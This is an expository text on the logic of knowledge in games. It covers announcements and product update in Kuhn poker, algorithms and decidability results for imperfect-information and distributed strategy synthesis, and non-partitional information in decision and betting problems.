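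Obscuro scored 85.1 per cent in 1,000 games against the best earlier program, and it was stronger than the best human players. But the method has no general guarantee, because a discarded position can affect the best move. The electronic mail game is an extreme case, since the players choose x after a thousand messages because of a state a thousand links away. A program that discarded that state could conclude that choosing y was safe.

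## How moves and announcements change what players know

Once we know what each player observes, we can compute the players' cells one move at a time. *Dynamic epistemic logic*, which logicians have developed since the late 1980s, computes the states and partitions after a move from those before it. The simplest move is a public announcement, which only deletes states.

### Announcements that delete states

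Suppose that after the deal in Kuhn poker, player 1 truthfully says "I do not hold the king". The statement is false in the deals KJ and KQ, so we delete them and keep the links among the other four.

| Deal | Player 1's cell, before and after | Player 2's cell before | Player 2's cell after |
|---|---|---|---|
| JQ | {JQ, JK} | {JQ, KQ} | {JQ} |
| JK | {JQ, JK} | {JK, QK} | {JK, QK} |
| QJ | {QJ, QK} | {QJ, KJ} | {QJ} |
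| QK | {QJ, QK} | {JK, QK} | {JK, QK} |

Player 1 learns nothing about player 2's card from the announcement. Player 2 learns his card if she holds the jack or the queen. If she holds the king, she already knew he didn't have it, and she still can't tell whether he has the jack or the queen. But whatever she holds, she now knows who has the higher card, and this is common knowledge because it is true at all four remaining deals. Before the announcement, player 1 had to hold the queen to be sure that she knew who had the higher card.

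A player can also learn from an announcement what another player knows, without learning anything new about the cards. In *Playing cards with Hintikka*, van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and Kooi (2005) deal three cards, one to each player, so that Anne has clubs, Bill has hearts and Cath has spades. When Anne says that she does not have hearts, Cath can work out that Anne has clubs. Bill already knew that Anne did not have hearts, so he learns nothing new about her card, but he now knows that Cath knows which card Anne has.

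Announcing an event P replaces player i's cell [h]_i with [h]_i ∩ P. After the announcement, player i knows an event F about the cards exactly when i already knew that P implies F. Conditioning a probability on P is similar, since it also discards the states outside P.

The deletion is justified only if it is common knowledge that the announcement is true. A dealer who checks player 1's card could guarantee this, but the rules of poker allow player 1 to lie. If he may lie, all six deals remain possible, and how much player 2 should believe him depends on player 1's strategy, as it does when player 1 bets.

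A truthful announcement can also become false as soon as someone makes it. Suppose player 1 tells player 2, "I have the king and you don't know it." This is true at KJ and KQ, so we delete the other four deals, after which player 2 knows that player 1 has the king. Van Ditmarsch (2001), in *Descriptions of game actions*, gives a similar example and points out that it has the same effect as putting the card face up on the table. It becomes common knowledge that the statement was true when player 1 made it. The muddy children's answers of "I don't know" become false in the same way.

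### Pairing states with actions

Deleting states is not enough to model a move that players observe differently. In *The Logic of Public Announcements, Common Knowledge, and Private Suspicions*, Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1999) therefore model players' uncertainty about a move in the same way as uncertainty about the state. An *action model* lists the actions that might be taking place. It gives each action a *precondition*, the event in which the action is possible, and specifies which actions each player cannot tell apart.

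*Product update* combines the states with the action model. The new states are the pairs (h, a) such that h satisfies the precondition of a. Two pairs are indistinguishable when both their parts are:

(h, a) ~_i (g, b) exactly when h ~_i g and a ~_i b

If a player's relations on states and on actions are both equivalence relations, so is the updated relation. The update rule assumes that a player's uncertainty about the state is independent of their uncertainty about the action, except that the action must be possible in the state. A public announcement of P is an action model with one action, whose precondition is P.

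In the envelope game, A can tell the actions c and d apart but E cannot. Both are possible at the root, so E cannot tell (∅, c) from (∅, d), and her cell is {c, d}. Both players can tell a from b, so after E answers, her cells are {ca, da} and {cb, db}. These cells form the coarsest of the four partitions that Battigalli and Bonanno's conditions allow. To get the finest, we add a move in which A opens the envelope, with one action for showing c and another for showing d.

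### A look at the third card

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker looks at the card that is out of play, while player 2 watches but can't see its face. The three possible actions are seeing J, seeing Q and seeing K. Each is possible only at the two deals that leave that card out, so each of the six deals allows one action and the product has six states. Only player 1 can tell the three actions apart.

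Player 1 could not previously tell QJ from QK. Now he can, because he sees the king at QJ and the jack at QK, and each of his cells contains one state. Player 2's cells are the same as before. She still doesn't know his card, but it is common knowledge that he knows hers.

If player 2 is unsure whether he has looked, we add a fourth action, "nothing", which is possible at every deal and which she cannot distinguish from the other three. Each deal now allows two actions, so there are twelve states. *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* models a similar case, in which Bob cannot tell whether Anne has read a letter or, if she has, what she learned.

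Finally, player 1 may look in secret, so that player 2 is certain that nothing has happened. Whichever card player 1 sees, the only action player 2 considers possible is "nothing".

| What player 2 thinks | States | What she considers possible at QJ after he looks |
|---|---|---|
| She sees him look | 6 | QJ and KJ, each with a look |
| He may have looked | 12 | QJ and KJ, each with a look and without |
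| She suspects nothing | 12 | QJ and KJ, each without a look |

In the last row, she does not consider the actual state possible. She is wrongly certain that player 1 does not know her card. Her relation is no longer reflexive, so it describes belief rather than knowledge. Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss (2009), in *Epistemic Logic and Information Update*, illustrate the same contrast with a coin in a closed box. If someone openly tells Bao which side of the coin is up, Amina knows that he knows, but if someone tells him outside the door, she may believe that he doesn't know either.

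The difference matters when player 1 then truthfully announces that he knows player 2's card. If player 2 saw him look, she learns nothing. If she thought he might have looked, she learns that he did. If she suspected nothing, the announcement deletes every state she considers possible. In the paper that introduced product update, the same thing happens to a child who sleeps while two others confer. The paper calls this an anomaly and does not attempt to model how the child would revise her beliefs.

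Choosing the action model can be the hardest part. In another of their scenarios, the child wakes and suspects that the other two have talked, and they can see that she suspects it. She must then allow for several things they might have told each other, and for the possibility that they said nothing. Baltag, Moss and Solecki tried several versions before settling on their model of this case.

### Laws linking action and knowledge

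Under product update, we can work out what a player will know after an action from what they know before it. Let [a]P be the event that P will hold after a if a is possible now. If a is possible, player i will know P after a exactly when i now knows [b]P for every action b that i cannot tell from a. In the envelope game, E cannot tell c from d, so she will know after c that the envelope contains c only if she knows at the root that both actions would put c in it. Since d would not, she won't know.

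Van Benthem approaches the same connection from the other side. He starts with a game tree whose cells could have come from anywhere and asks what it means for a law about action and knowledge to hold there. One such law is

K_i [a]P ⊆ [a] K_i P

In words, if i knows that a will bring about P, then i knows P after a. This condition holds for every event P exactly when the tree satisfies the following diagram, where the dotted lines must exist whenever the solid ones do.

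```
   h  · · · ~_i · · ·  g
   |                   :
   a                   a
   |                   :
   ha ----- ~_i -----  ga
```

So every history that i cannot distinguish from ha has the form ga, where i cannot distinguish g from h. This guarantees the law. Suppose i knows at h that a brings about P. Then [a]P holds at every g in the cell of h, so P holds at every such ga. These include every history in the cell of ha, so i knows P at ha. Conversely, suppose the diagram fails at h, and let P be the set of all histories ga with g in the cell of h. Then i knows at h that a brings about P, but the cell of ha contains a history outside P, so i does not know P at ha and the law fails.

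Under perfect recall for a player's own moves, a player who knows before a move that something will be true after it also knows it once he has moved. Van Benthem gives the example of a drinker for whom this fails. The drinker may know before having one more beer that he will make a fool of himself, but not know afterwards that he is doing so. Perfect recall also fails for a player 1 in Kuhn poker who checks and forgets his card. If he holds the queen, he knows before checking that he will still hold it afterwards, but after checking he doesn't know which card he holds.

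We must change the law for moves by other players. At the root, E knows that if A plays c, c will be in the envelope. But after A plays c, E does not know that c is in the envelope, even though she remembers everything. We therefore replace the single action in the law with "any move A could make". If E knows that P will hold whatever A does, she knows P after A has moved.

Van Benthem and Liu prove that, for players with perfect recall, the law holds for every knowledge program as well as for single actions. A player who knows at the start what such a plan will achieve therefore still knows it at the end.

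The converse law is

[a] K_i P ⊆ K_i [a]P

One law relating actions to knowledge is that if player i would know P after action a, then i already knows that P would hold after a. This requires that if i cannot tell history h from history g, and a is possible at both, then i cannot tell ha from ga. The law fails for actions such as reading a paper, since readers learn things they didn't know the paper would teach them. In Kuhn poker, it fails if we treat "look at the third card" as a single action. At QJ, player 1 will know after looking that player 2 has the jack, but he doesn't know beforehand that player 2 will turn out to have it.

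We can restore the law by describing the look as three actions, one for each card he might see. He sees the king at QJ and the jack at QK, so his moves at the two deals now differ. Van Benthem similarly suggests that if players learn at the end that the game is over, the model should include an extra move that signals this.

### When a tree comes from product update

Product update also satisfies a requirement that van Benthem calls *uniformity*. If a player cannot tell move a from move b on one occasion, they can never tell them apart. More precisely, if ha ~_i gb, then h′a ~_i g′b for any h′ and g′ that i cannot tell apart, provided both moves are possible.

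This fails if A and E play two rounds, the first with an envelope and the second with a postcard, and we call A's moves c and d in both. E cannot tell c from d in the first round but can in the second. We can again fix the model by describing the moves in more detail, as "seal c", "seal d", "write c openly" and "write d openly".

Perfect recall, the converse law and uniformity together determine product update. Any tree whose cells come from product update has all three properties, as long as players can tell their own actions apart. Conversely, if a tree has all three, we relate action a to action b for player i when the tree contains histories ha and gb that i cannot tell apart. Product update with these relations then reproduces the tree's cells, which we can check one stage at a time.

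1. The cells agree at the start, because we take the starting cells from the tree.
2. Suppose the tree links ha and gb for player i. By perfect recall it also links h and g, and a is related to b by definition. Product update therefore links ha and gb.
3. Suppose product update links ha and gb. Then h and g are linked at the previous stage, where the cells agree, and a is related to b. So somewhere in the tree, a and b lead to histories that i cannot tell apart. By uniformity, they do so here too, and the tree links ha and gb.

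Van Benthem and Liu later merged the last two properties into one. Since i cannot tell ha from itself, uniformity already implies that identical moves preserve ignorance. They also required that if two histories agree on the facts and on everything the players know about the facts and each other, an action must be possible at both or at neither. The father's opening announcement to the muddy children violates this condition because he makes it only once, although it remains true. To allow for such moves, preconditions must be able to refer to what has already happened.

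Other kinds of player need different update rules. Van Benthem and Liu describe *memory-free* players, who can tell two histories apart only if they can tell the last moves apart. Such players know little but can still do well. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, beat much more sophisticated rivals.

Van Benthem concludes that the logic of players who never forget and never learn by miracle may be more complex than the logic of arbitrary players. When both interchange laws hold, actions and uncertainty can form a grid, and logicians can use grids to encode tiling problems that no program can solve in general.

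### What the rules tell a player, and what the player works out

In product update, the players' knowledge during play is something we compute. Li and Wang use this to separate two things that an information set can represent: the information that the rules give a player, and the uncertainty that the player actually has during play. They summarise the connection in a formula:

Game runs = Game rules × Player assumptions

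The rules consist of the available moves and the information each player receives at each position. The assumptions about the players are what they are unsure of at the start, which actions they can tell apart, and how they update their knowledge. Li and Wang then compute the cells stage by stage, using product update with one more condition. Player i cannot tell ha from gb when i could not tell h from g, cannot tell a from b, and, under the added condition, gets the same information from the rules at both new positions.

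A player who remembers earlier moves can know more than she sees in the current position. In a card game, for example, she may see only her own hand, whose turn it is and the cards played in the current round. This information is the same whether or not her opponent holds the three of spades. But if she remembers that someone played that card in an earlier round, she knows that her opponent doesn't have it.

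Players can also observe more than the rules provide for. Suppose the envelope is so thin that E can read the letter through it. Under the rules, c and d are still in the same cell, because the rules give E no information about the letter. But she can tell the two actions apart, so during play her cells are {c} and {d}, as with the postcard.

Li and Wang prove that the two views coincide in two situations. In a game of perfect information, every player knows the exact position from the rules, so it makes no difference which actions the players can tell apart. In other games, suppose that everyone knows the starting position and remembers everything they have learned from the rules. The cells during play then match those we get from the rules alone exactly when players never learn anything from watching the actions that they don't learn from the rules. The game with the thin envelope doesn't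 meet this condition. Kuhn poker does if we treat the deal as a move, because the rules let players see their own cards and all the bets.

The separation is only partly successful. In one of the puzzles that motivated it, player 2 can infer player 1's move because she knows that he is rational. In Li and Wang's model, however, players learn only from their earlier knowledge, their observations and the rules, so player 2 remains unsure. They suggest adding the players' expected strategies to the model, much as Huang and van der Meyden include strategies in the state. Li and Wang also admit that the boundary is sometimes unclear. For example, the players' uncertainty about a shuffled deck could count as an assumption about the players or as part of the rules.

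### Games made of epistemic moves

We can specify a game by its opening states and an action model, then use product update to generate the tree and its cells. In *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Maubert, Pinchinat and Schwarzentruber (2019) study when a program can decide whether someone has a strategy to reach a given goal, such as "player 2 knows the deal and player 1 does not know that she does". The answer depends on which moves the game allows. In one version of the problem, a controller plays against an environment, and both see everything. In the other, a team of players must win with uniform strategies.

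| Moves allowed | All-seeing controller | Team with partial information |
|---|---|---|
| Public announcements | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Public actions, which may also change facts | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Actions whose conditions and effects concern only facts, but which may be hidden | Decidable | Undecidable, unless the players form a hierarchy of information |
| All actions | Undecidable | Undecidable |

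An announcement either deletes states or changes nothing, so with six deals at most five announcements can have any effect. But hidden actions and whispers can make the model grow without limit. If player 1 may or may not have looked at the third card, there are twelve states, and a second possible look doubles this to 24. In one of van Ditmarsch's examples, player 1 whispers to player 2 the name of a card player 1 does not hold, while player 3 sees them whispering. Player 1 can name either of two cards in each of the six deals, which again gives twelve states.

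Maubert, Murano and colleagues (2020) extend the results to goals about a whole course of play. For example, a team of drones may have to ensure that at every moment, at least one of them knows whether each zone is safe. If all actions are public, a program can still decide whether the team can succeed, because such actions produce only finitely many different models.

*Reasoning under uncertainty in the game of Cops and Robbers* (2025) applies these methods to a pursuit game in which the players have limited sight. The paper adds a condition to the usual product rule and computes a new model of the players' knowledge after every move.

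In a sabotage game, a runner tries to reach a goal in a network while a blocker removes connections. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) gives an example in which the blocker knows only that the runner is at one of two points, each connected to the goal. The blocker could win with perfect information but has to guess which connection to cut. The blocker is in the same position as E in the envelope game.

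*I Would If I Could* (2026) examines games in which players can gain or lose actions during play. Because players know which actions they have, such a change can give them information. Suppose E knows that someone removes the answer a from the envelope game if the envelope contains d. She then learns what is in the envelope by checking whether she can still play a. This resembles an announcement to E alone, but the logic lets the modeller decide who else finds out that her options have changed.

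## Infinite games: observations compared with relations over histories

Kuhn poker has 55 histories, so we can list every cell. We cannot do this for a game without a last move, such as the one between a lift controller and the passengers who press its buttons, because it has infinitely many histories. A program that looks for a strategy in such a game needs a finite description of which histories the player cannot tell apart. Berwanger and Doyen compare two kinds of description. Both assume that every move comes from a finite list, and that the player has perfect recall and always knows how many moves have been made.

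### Machines that describe a relation

Both descriptions use a *finite-state machine*, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads a history one move at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and the move it has just read.

An *observation machine* outputs a signal from a finite list after each move. The player sees and remembers every signal but does not see the moves. Two histories are indistinguishable when they produce the same sequence of signals. Berwanger and Doyen give an example with two moves, a and b. The machine outputs 2 if the move is a and an odd number of bs came before it, and 1 otherwise. It needs only two states, to track whether the number of bs so far is even or odd. After two moves, the cells of indistinguishable histories are {aa, ab, bb}, with signals 1, 1, and {ba}, with signals 1, 2.

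A *two-history machine* reads two histories of the same length, one move from each at every step, and accepts the pair if the player cannot tell them apart. Not every such machine describes an equivalence relation with perfect recall, but a program can check this in time proportional to the cube of the machine's size.

We can turn any observation machine into a two-history machine by running one copy on each history and permanently rejecting the pair as soon as the copies output different signals. The new machine's size is roughly the square of the old one's. The reverse conversion is not always possible, although every equivalence relation can be represented by signals if infinitely many are allowed.

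Berwanger and Doyen's counterexample has three moves, a, b and c. Two histories are indistinguishable if they are identical or if neither contains c. The player sees nothing until c occurs, when she learns the whole history, and she sees every move after that. A machine that reads two histories in parallel needs only four states to recognise this relation. The states record whether the histories have differed, whether c has occurred, and whether the machine has already rejected the pair.

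After n moves without c, the player's cell contains 2ⁿ histories. If the next move is c, she learns which of them is the actual one, so she can end up in any of 2ⁿ different cells. If the next move is a or b, there is only one cell she can end up in. A single step can therefore lead to 2ⁿ + 1 different cells, which is 1,025 when n = 10. An observation machine with k signals can split a cell into at most k parts at each step, so no observation machine describes this relation, whatever the value of k.

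### When an observation machine is enough

The *information tree* has a node for each of the player's cells. A branch leads from one cell to another when adding a move to some history in the first gives a history in the second. Branching is *bounded* if the same number limits how many branches leave each cell. Berwanger and Doyen prove that a relation given by a two-history machine can also be given by an observation machine exactly when its information tree has bounded branching.

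The condition is necessary because a cell can split into at most k parts per step. For sufficiency, suppose that no cell has more than k branches. We identify each cell by its first history in dictionary order. We then order the cells that follow a given cell by these histories, number them from 1 up to at most k, and use the numbers as signals. Two histories produce the same sequence of signals exactly when they pass through the same cells. A finite-state machine can compute the numbers, because comparing histories in dictionary order and checking the relation both take only finite memory.

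A program can test for bounded branching in time exponential in the size of the two-history machine. If the relation passes, the program can build an observation machine of at most triply exponential size. Berwanger and Doyen show that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Suppose a player sees nothing during the first k moves, each of which is a or b, then learns them all at once and sees everything afterwards. A two-history machine with 2k states can describe this. An observation machine has to store the first k moves to reveal them together, which takes 2ᵏ states and 2ᵏ signals. For k = 20, the two-history machine has 40 states and the observation machine has more than a million.

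Relations are therefore more general and more compact than observations. But the standard methods for finding strategies in infinite games work on trees with bounded branching, so they apply directly only to observations.

### Tracking the possible positions

Reif's *The complexity of two-player games of incomplete information* (1984) introduced the basic method for one player with imperfect information. The game has finitely many positions, and what can happen next depends only on the current one. The player's cell may contain more and more histories as play goes on, but she needs to track only the positions in which those histories end.

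Suppose that K is the set of positions she considers possible. If she takes action x and then observes o, her new set is

K′ = {positions that x can lead to from some position in K} ∩ {positions where she observes o}

For example, suppose an opponent hides a ball in the left or right half of a covered tray. The player can open one half, or tilt the tray so that the ball rolls to the right. She wins if she opens the half with the ball in it. If she opens the other half, the opponent takes the ball back and hides it again. The four positions are S (the opponent has the ball), L and R (the ball is in the left or right half) and W (she has won). She can tell all four apart except L and R.

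| Positions she considers possible | After opening left | After opening right | After tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| {S} | {L, R} | {L, R} | {L, R} |
| {L, R} | {W} or {S} | {W} or {S} | {R} |
| {R} | {S} | {W} | {R} |

At S, the opponent hides the ball whatever the player does. From {L, R}, opening the left half leads to W if the ball was there and to S if it was not. She can see which has happened, so her new set is {W} or {S}. Tilting leads to R from both L and R, so she knows where the ball is without seeing it.

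We can treat these sets as the positions of a new game with perfect information, in which the opponent chooses whenever an action has two possible results. Working backwards, which failed in the envelope game, now gives the right answer. She wins at {R} by opening the right half, so she wins at {L, R} by tilting first. She also wins at {S}, because any action there leads to {L, R}. She needs some memory, because she cannot see the ball at either {L, R} or {R} but must act differently at each.

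*Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2007) proves that the player has a winning strategy in the original game exactly when she has one in the game over sets. Her goal can concern the whole infinite play, for example to return to a charging point infinitely often, provided that her observations determine whether she has achieved it.

The proof uses the fact that every position in one of her sets is the end of a history that fits her observations. If a strategy loses in the game over sets, we look for a real play in which it also loses. This is simple if the loss occurs after finitely many moves. Otherwise, we need a single infinite play that fits all her observations. One exists because the sets are finite and every position in a set follows from some position in the set before it.

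The drawback is the number of sets, since a graph with N positions has 2ᴺ − 1 non-empty sets of positions. The tray has 15, of which only four can arise, but a graph with 100 positions has about 10³⁰. When the input lists all the positions, deciding whether a player with imperfect information can force play to reach a target is complete for exponential time, a result that Chatterjee and colleagues credit to Reif. Every method therefore takes exponential time on some games. With perfect information, a program can decide the same question in polynomial time.

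Programs can still avoid it in many games. If a player can win when she considers a set of positions possible, she can also win with any non-empty subset, since she then knows more. Chatterjee and colleagues use this fact to store only the largest winning sets. *Parity Games, Imperfect Information and Structural Complexity* (Puchala and Rabinovich, 2017) considers games in which at most r positions ever look alike. Each group of similar positions then has fewer than 2ʳ non-empty subsets, so if r is fixed, the number of sets grows only in proportion to the number of positions. This suits a controller whose sensors do not become less precise as the system grows. Without such a limit, the problem remains hard even on very simple graphs. *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) instead works with abstractions of what the player remembers.

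### Carrying the method over to relations

The set of possible positions may not be enough when a later move can reveal much about the past. Berwanger, Doyen and Soullard (2023), in *Synthesising Full-Information Protocols*, study games with one active player and several passive observers. Whenever a link opens from an observer to the player, the player receives everything the observer has seen. If the observer gets one bit in each of 100 rounds and the link opens in round 101, the player's cell then has 2¹⁰⁰ successors.

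Suppose that in such a game the player considers positions L and R possible. The observer may know the actual position or be as unsure as the player. The player's set is {L, R} in both cases, but she could learn different things from the link. Berwanger and colleagues therefore record what she considers possible about the knowledge she would have if she pooled her observations with each group of observers. This gives sets whose members are themselves built from sets.

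Without observers, the method of Berwanger and colleagues is the same as tracking the possible positions. Each observer adds an exponential to the complexity, so one observer makes it doubly exponential and two make it triply exponential. They prove that this growth is unavoidable, which they find surprising for a game with a single decision maker.

Two-history machines can describe relations that no number of observers can produce. Suppose a fourth move, #, divides the history into blocks. If c occurs in a block, the player learns everything in that block; otherwise she never learns what was in it. An observer who reported on one block would also reveal the hidden blocks before it, so every block needs a new observer. As of 2023, nobody knew whether a program could always decide if a player has a winning strategy when a two-history machine describes her information. Berwanger and colleagues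 prove that if such a program exists, no tower of exponentials of fixed height limits its running time.

Their method works because it assigns every history one of finitely many summaries, with three properties:

1. If two histories have the same summary, they still do after the same move.
2. Histories with the same summary count the same way towards winning.
3. If two histories have the same summary, the same summaries occur in their two cells.

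*Regular Games with Imperfect Information Are Not That Regular* (Doyen, 2024) calls a game *regular* if it has such a summary. In the tray game, the current position alone lacks the third property, because when the ball is at R, the player's cell may also contain a history that ends at L, unless she has just tilted the tray. The position together with her set of possible positions has all three. The same kind of summary works for every observation machine, so all these games are regular.

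In a regular game, we can build a finite game with perfect information from the summaries. If strategies do not randomise, the player can win this game exactly when she can win the original.

### Strategies that randomise

If the player cannot tilt the tray, the ball may always be in the half she doesn't open, so no strategy without randomisation is certain to win. But if she tosses a coin each time to decide which half to open, the chance that she has still not won after k attempts is 1/2ᵏ, and she wins eventually with probability 1.

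In the game over sets, the coin does not help. From {L, R}, opening either half can lead to {W} or {S}, and the opponent chooses between them after seeing which half she opened, so he can always choose {S}. In the real game, he has to hide the ball before she tosses the coin. This difference does not matter when the player doesn't randomise, since an opponent who knows her strategy can predict which half she will open.

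Doyen discusses an equivalent example, the game of matching pennies. For observation machines, a remedy is to use a game whose positions record both the actual position and the player's set, and let her see only the set. The opponent then has to commit to an actual position. Randomised strategies in this game correspond one to one with those in the original and give the same probabilities.

Doyen shows that this remedy can fail in regular games more generally. In his counterexample, the player has two cells in the original game, but the game built from the summaries merges them into one. If she always takes one action in the first cell and the other in the second, no strategy in the smaller game gives the same probabilities as hers against every opponent.

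Doyen nevertheless gives a program that decides whether a player in a regular game can win with probability 1 when her goal is to reach a target or to keep returning to it. The program finds the summaries from which she can do this, and it lets her take an action only if the action is safe at every history in her cell. An action is safe if she can still win with probability 1 from every point it can lead to. She then chooses at random among the safe actions. Opening either half of the tray is safe, because a wrong guess only starts another round. If a wrong guess ended the game, as it does for the robber in the vault, neither would be safe. The program's running time is proportional to the square of the number of summaries.

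Some questions about randomised strategies are undecidable even for observation machines. For example, no program can decide for every game whether the player can win with probability at least 3/4.

### Two partners with different information

In a finite game, a program can try every combination of uniform strategies to find out whether a team can win. If play can go on forever, there may be no way to find out. Gary Peterson and John Reif showed this for multiplayer games in 1979. *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1990) shows the same for computer systems, even those with only two components that receive separate inputs.

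We can see why by imagining an examination. Two partners sit in separate rooms, and both know the program of an idealised computer. A snapshot of the computation records the contents of the computer's memory and which step it has reached. An examiner can ask either partner for the next snapshot, and neither hears the other's questions. A referee, who is a finite-state machine, applies these rules:

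1. The first snapshot each partner gives must be the starting one.
2. If both answer at once and have had the same number of questions, their snapshots must be identical.
3. If both answer at once and partner 1 has had one more question, his snapshot must be the one that comes directly after hers.
4. The partners lose if a snapshot shows that the computation has stopped.

The partners win outright if partner 1 ever falls behind or gets more than one question ahead, so the referee only has to track whether partner 1 is level or one question ahead. The referee can compare two snapshots symbol by symbol as the partners recite them, because one step of the computation changes only a few neighbouring symbols. But the referee could not compare two successive snapshots from the same partner, because that would require storing the first, which may be of any length.

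Neither partner knows how many questions the other has had, so each answer must satisfy the rules whatever that number is. The first snapshots must be correct. Partner 1's second snapshot must show the step directly after partner 2's first, so it must be correct too, and her second must be identical to his. The same reasoning applies to every later snapshot, so the partners can avoid losing only by reciting the true computation. They can therefore win exactly when the computation never stops, and no program can decide this for every computation.

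The argument resembles the one for the electronic mail game, where a chain of doubts led back from any number of messages to the state with none. It also shows why tracking possible positions is not enough. We would also have to track what each partner thinks about the other's information, and the levels of such reasoning can increase without limit as play goes on.

### Information patterns that avoid the problem

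Reif and Peterson (1981), in *Decision Algorithms for Multiplayer Games of Incomplete Information*, already gave methods for some classes of multiplayer games. The best-known solvable class has *hierarchical information*. We can put the players in an order such that each can distinguish any two histories that the next one can:

~_1 ⊆ ~_2 ⊆ ~_3 ⊆ ...

In the examination, partner 1 would then also hear partner 2's questions, and the partners could pass without simulating the computation. She always gives the starting snapshot, and he gives it as his first answer. After that, he gives the starting snapshot when they have had the same number of questions, and the next snapshot when he is one ahead. This works unless the computation stops within one step.

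A program can decide whether a team with hierarchical information can win, but the computation required is a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the number of players. Maubert and colleagues rely on this result to treat hidden actions. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) uses the result to check properties that compare several runs of a system, such as whether runs with different secrets look the same to an outsider. The paper translates the check into a game in which the players always form a hierarchy.

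For systems whose components run in step and communicate through fixed channels, the problem is decidable exactly when, of any two components, one is always at least as well informed as the other. In *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies*, Berwanger, Mathew and van den Bogaard (2015) show that a program can still decide whether the team can win if this order changes during play, or if it lapses for a while and then returns.

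The problem is usually even harder if the components do not run in step, but it becomes solvable in some cases if they share everything they know whenever they meet. Genest, Gimbert and colleagues (2012), in *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures*, prove this for systems whose network of possible meetings contains no loops. The complexity is again a tower of exponentials, with the same height as the tree that the network forms.

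## When uncertainty does not form an equivalence relation

All the methods above assume that a player's cells do not overlap. They cannot overlap when her uncertainty comes from a signal and she draws every conclusion she can from it. But people often miss conclusions, and sometimes they have no sharp signal. We have already seen reflexivity fail when player 2 was wrongly certain that player 1 had not looked at the third card. Symmetry and transitivity can fail even for people who are never certain of anything false.

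### A dog that does not bark

Suppose a guard dog barks when there is an intruder and is silent otherwise. A householder who hears barking knows that there is an intruder. When the dog is silent, she does not notice the silence, so she cannot rule out either state. Write P(h) for the set of states she considers possible at h:

P(bark) = {bark}

P(silence) = {bark, silence}

The relation holds from silence to bark but not from bark to silence. It is still reflexive and transitive, so whatever she knows is true, and she knows that she knows it.

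| Event E | Where she knows E | Where she does not know E | Where she knows that she does not know E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state | nowhere | both states | both states |
| {bark} | bark | silence | nowhere |
| {silence} | nowhere | both states | both states |
| {bark, silence} | both states | nowhere | nowhere |

Negative introspection fails in the second row. When the dog is silent, she does not know that it has barked. But she cannot rule out the state where it has barked and she knows it, so she does not know that she does not know this.

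*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) takes this case from a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes notices that a dog did nothing in the night. The same pattern fits people who ignore unpleasant news and people who look for a proof of a theorem. Someone who finds a proof knows that the theorem is true, but someone who fails to find one does not know that it is false.

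### More information, worse decisions

Finer information never hurts a lone decision maker whose information sets form a partition, but it can hurt one whose information sets overlap. Geanakoplos assumes that people with overlapping sets take their information at face value. At each state h, they choose the action with the highest average payoff over P(h), weighting each state by its prior probability.

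We can adapt his examples to a person who receives two reports, at most one of which is bad, and who remembers only good news. Both reports are good (GG) with probability 3/7, only the first is good (GB) with probability 2/7, and only the second is good (BG) with probability 2/7. She can take a bet that wins 1 if both are good and loses 1 otherwise.

| Reports | What she considers possible | Probability she gives to GG | Her choice |
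|---|---|---|---|
| GG | GG | 1 | Bet |
| GB | GG, GB | 3/5 | Bet |
| BG | GG, BG | 3/5 | Bet |

She always bets, so her expected payoff is 3/7 − 4/7 = −1/7. If she had received no reports, she would have given GG a probability of 3/7 and declined the bet, for a payoff of 0.

Geanakoplos proves that a person with information P does at least as well as she would with any coarser partition, in every decision problem, exactly when P has three properties. What she knows must be true, she must know what she knows, and P must be *nested*, meaning that any two of her sets are disjoint or one contains the other. Here {GG, GB} and {GG, BG} overlap, but neither contains the other. The sets would be nested if she remembered the reports in a fixed order, never the second without the first. At BG she would then remember nothing and decline the bet, averaging 3/7 − 2/7 = 1/7.

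His example of a failure of positive introspection has three equally likely states. At states 1 and 3 a person considers all three possible, but at state 2 he considers only 2 and 3 possible. A bet loses 2 at states 1 and 2 and wins 3 at state 3. He declines it when he considers all three states possible and accepts it at state 2, so he bets only when he will lose. If he noticed that he was about to bet, he could work out that the state was 2.

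The householder's sets have all three properties. If intruders come half the time, and a bet that there is an intruder wins 1 if correct and loses 2 if not, she bets when the dog barks and declines when it is silent. Her average payoff is 1/2, whereas without the dog she would always decline and get 0.

### Betting and agreement

If the person with the two reports faces an opponent who knows nothing about them, it is an equilibrium for both always to bet, although she loses 1/7 on average to him. This could not happen between players with partitions and a common prior, since a bet only moves money from one to the other and they cannot both expect to gain. Geanakoplos shows that such betting cannot occur in equilibrium when every player's sets have the three properties. If any player's sets lack one of them, we can design a game in which it does occur. Nobody could profit from the householder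 in this way, because an opponent who cannot hear the dog would refuse her bet, since she would accept it only when the dog had barked.

Aumann's agreement theorem requires even weaker assumptions. *Ignoring ignorance and Agreeing to Disagree* (Samet 1990) proves that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that their posteriors differ, even if they do not always know what they do not know. The result assumes only that whatever a person knows is true, that the person knows that they know it, and that everything they know in a given state follows from finitely many propositions.

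Overlapping sets do not spoil the theorem because we can subtract the overlap. Suppose the person with the reports gives some event the same probability r at all three states. Then the event has probability r given each of her sets {GG, GB}, {GG, BG} and {GG}. To find its overall probability, we add its probabilities within the first two sets and subtract its probability within {GG}, which we have counted twice:

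r × 5/7 + r × 5/7 − r × 3/7 = r

So the event has probability r overall, as it would if she had a partition, and the rest of Aumann's proof goes through. The same subtraction explains why she loses her bets, because it preserves equations but can turn positive gains into a loss. The bet looks good to her at every state, since it contributes a gain of 1/7 over each of the larger sets and 3/7 over {GG}. But her overall expected gain is the sum over the larger sets minus the gain over {GG}, which is 1/7 + 1/7 − 3/7 = −1/7.

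Samet also drops the requirement that what people know is true. The result still holds if the prior gives probability zero to every state where somebody "knows" something false, and if everyone always considers at least one state possible.

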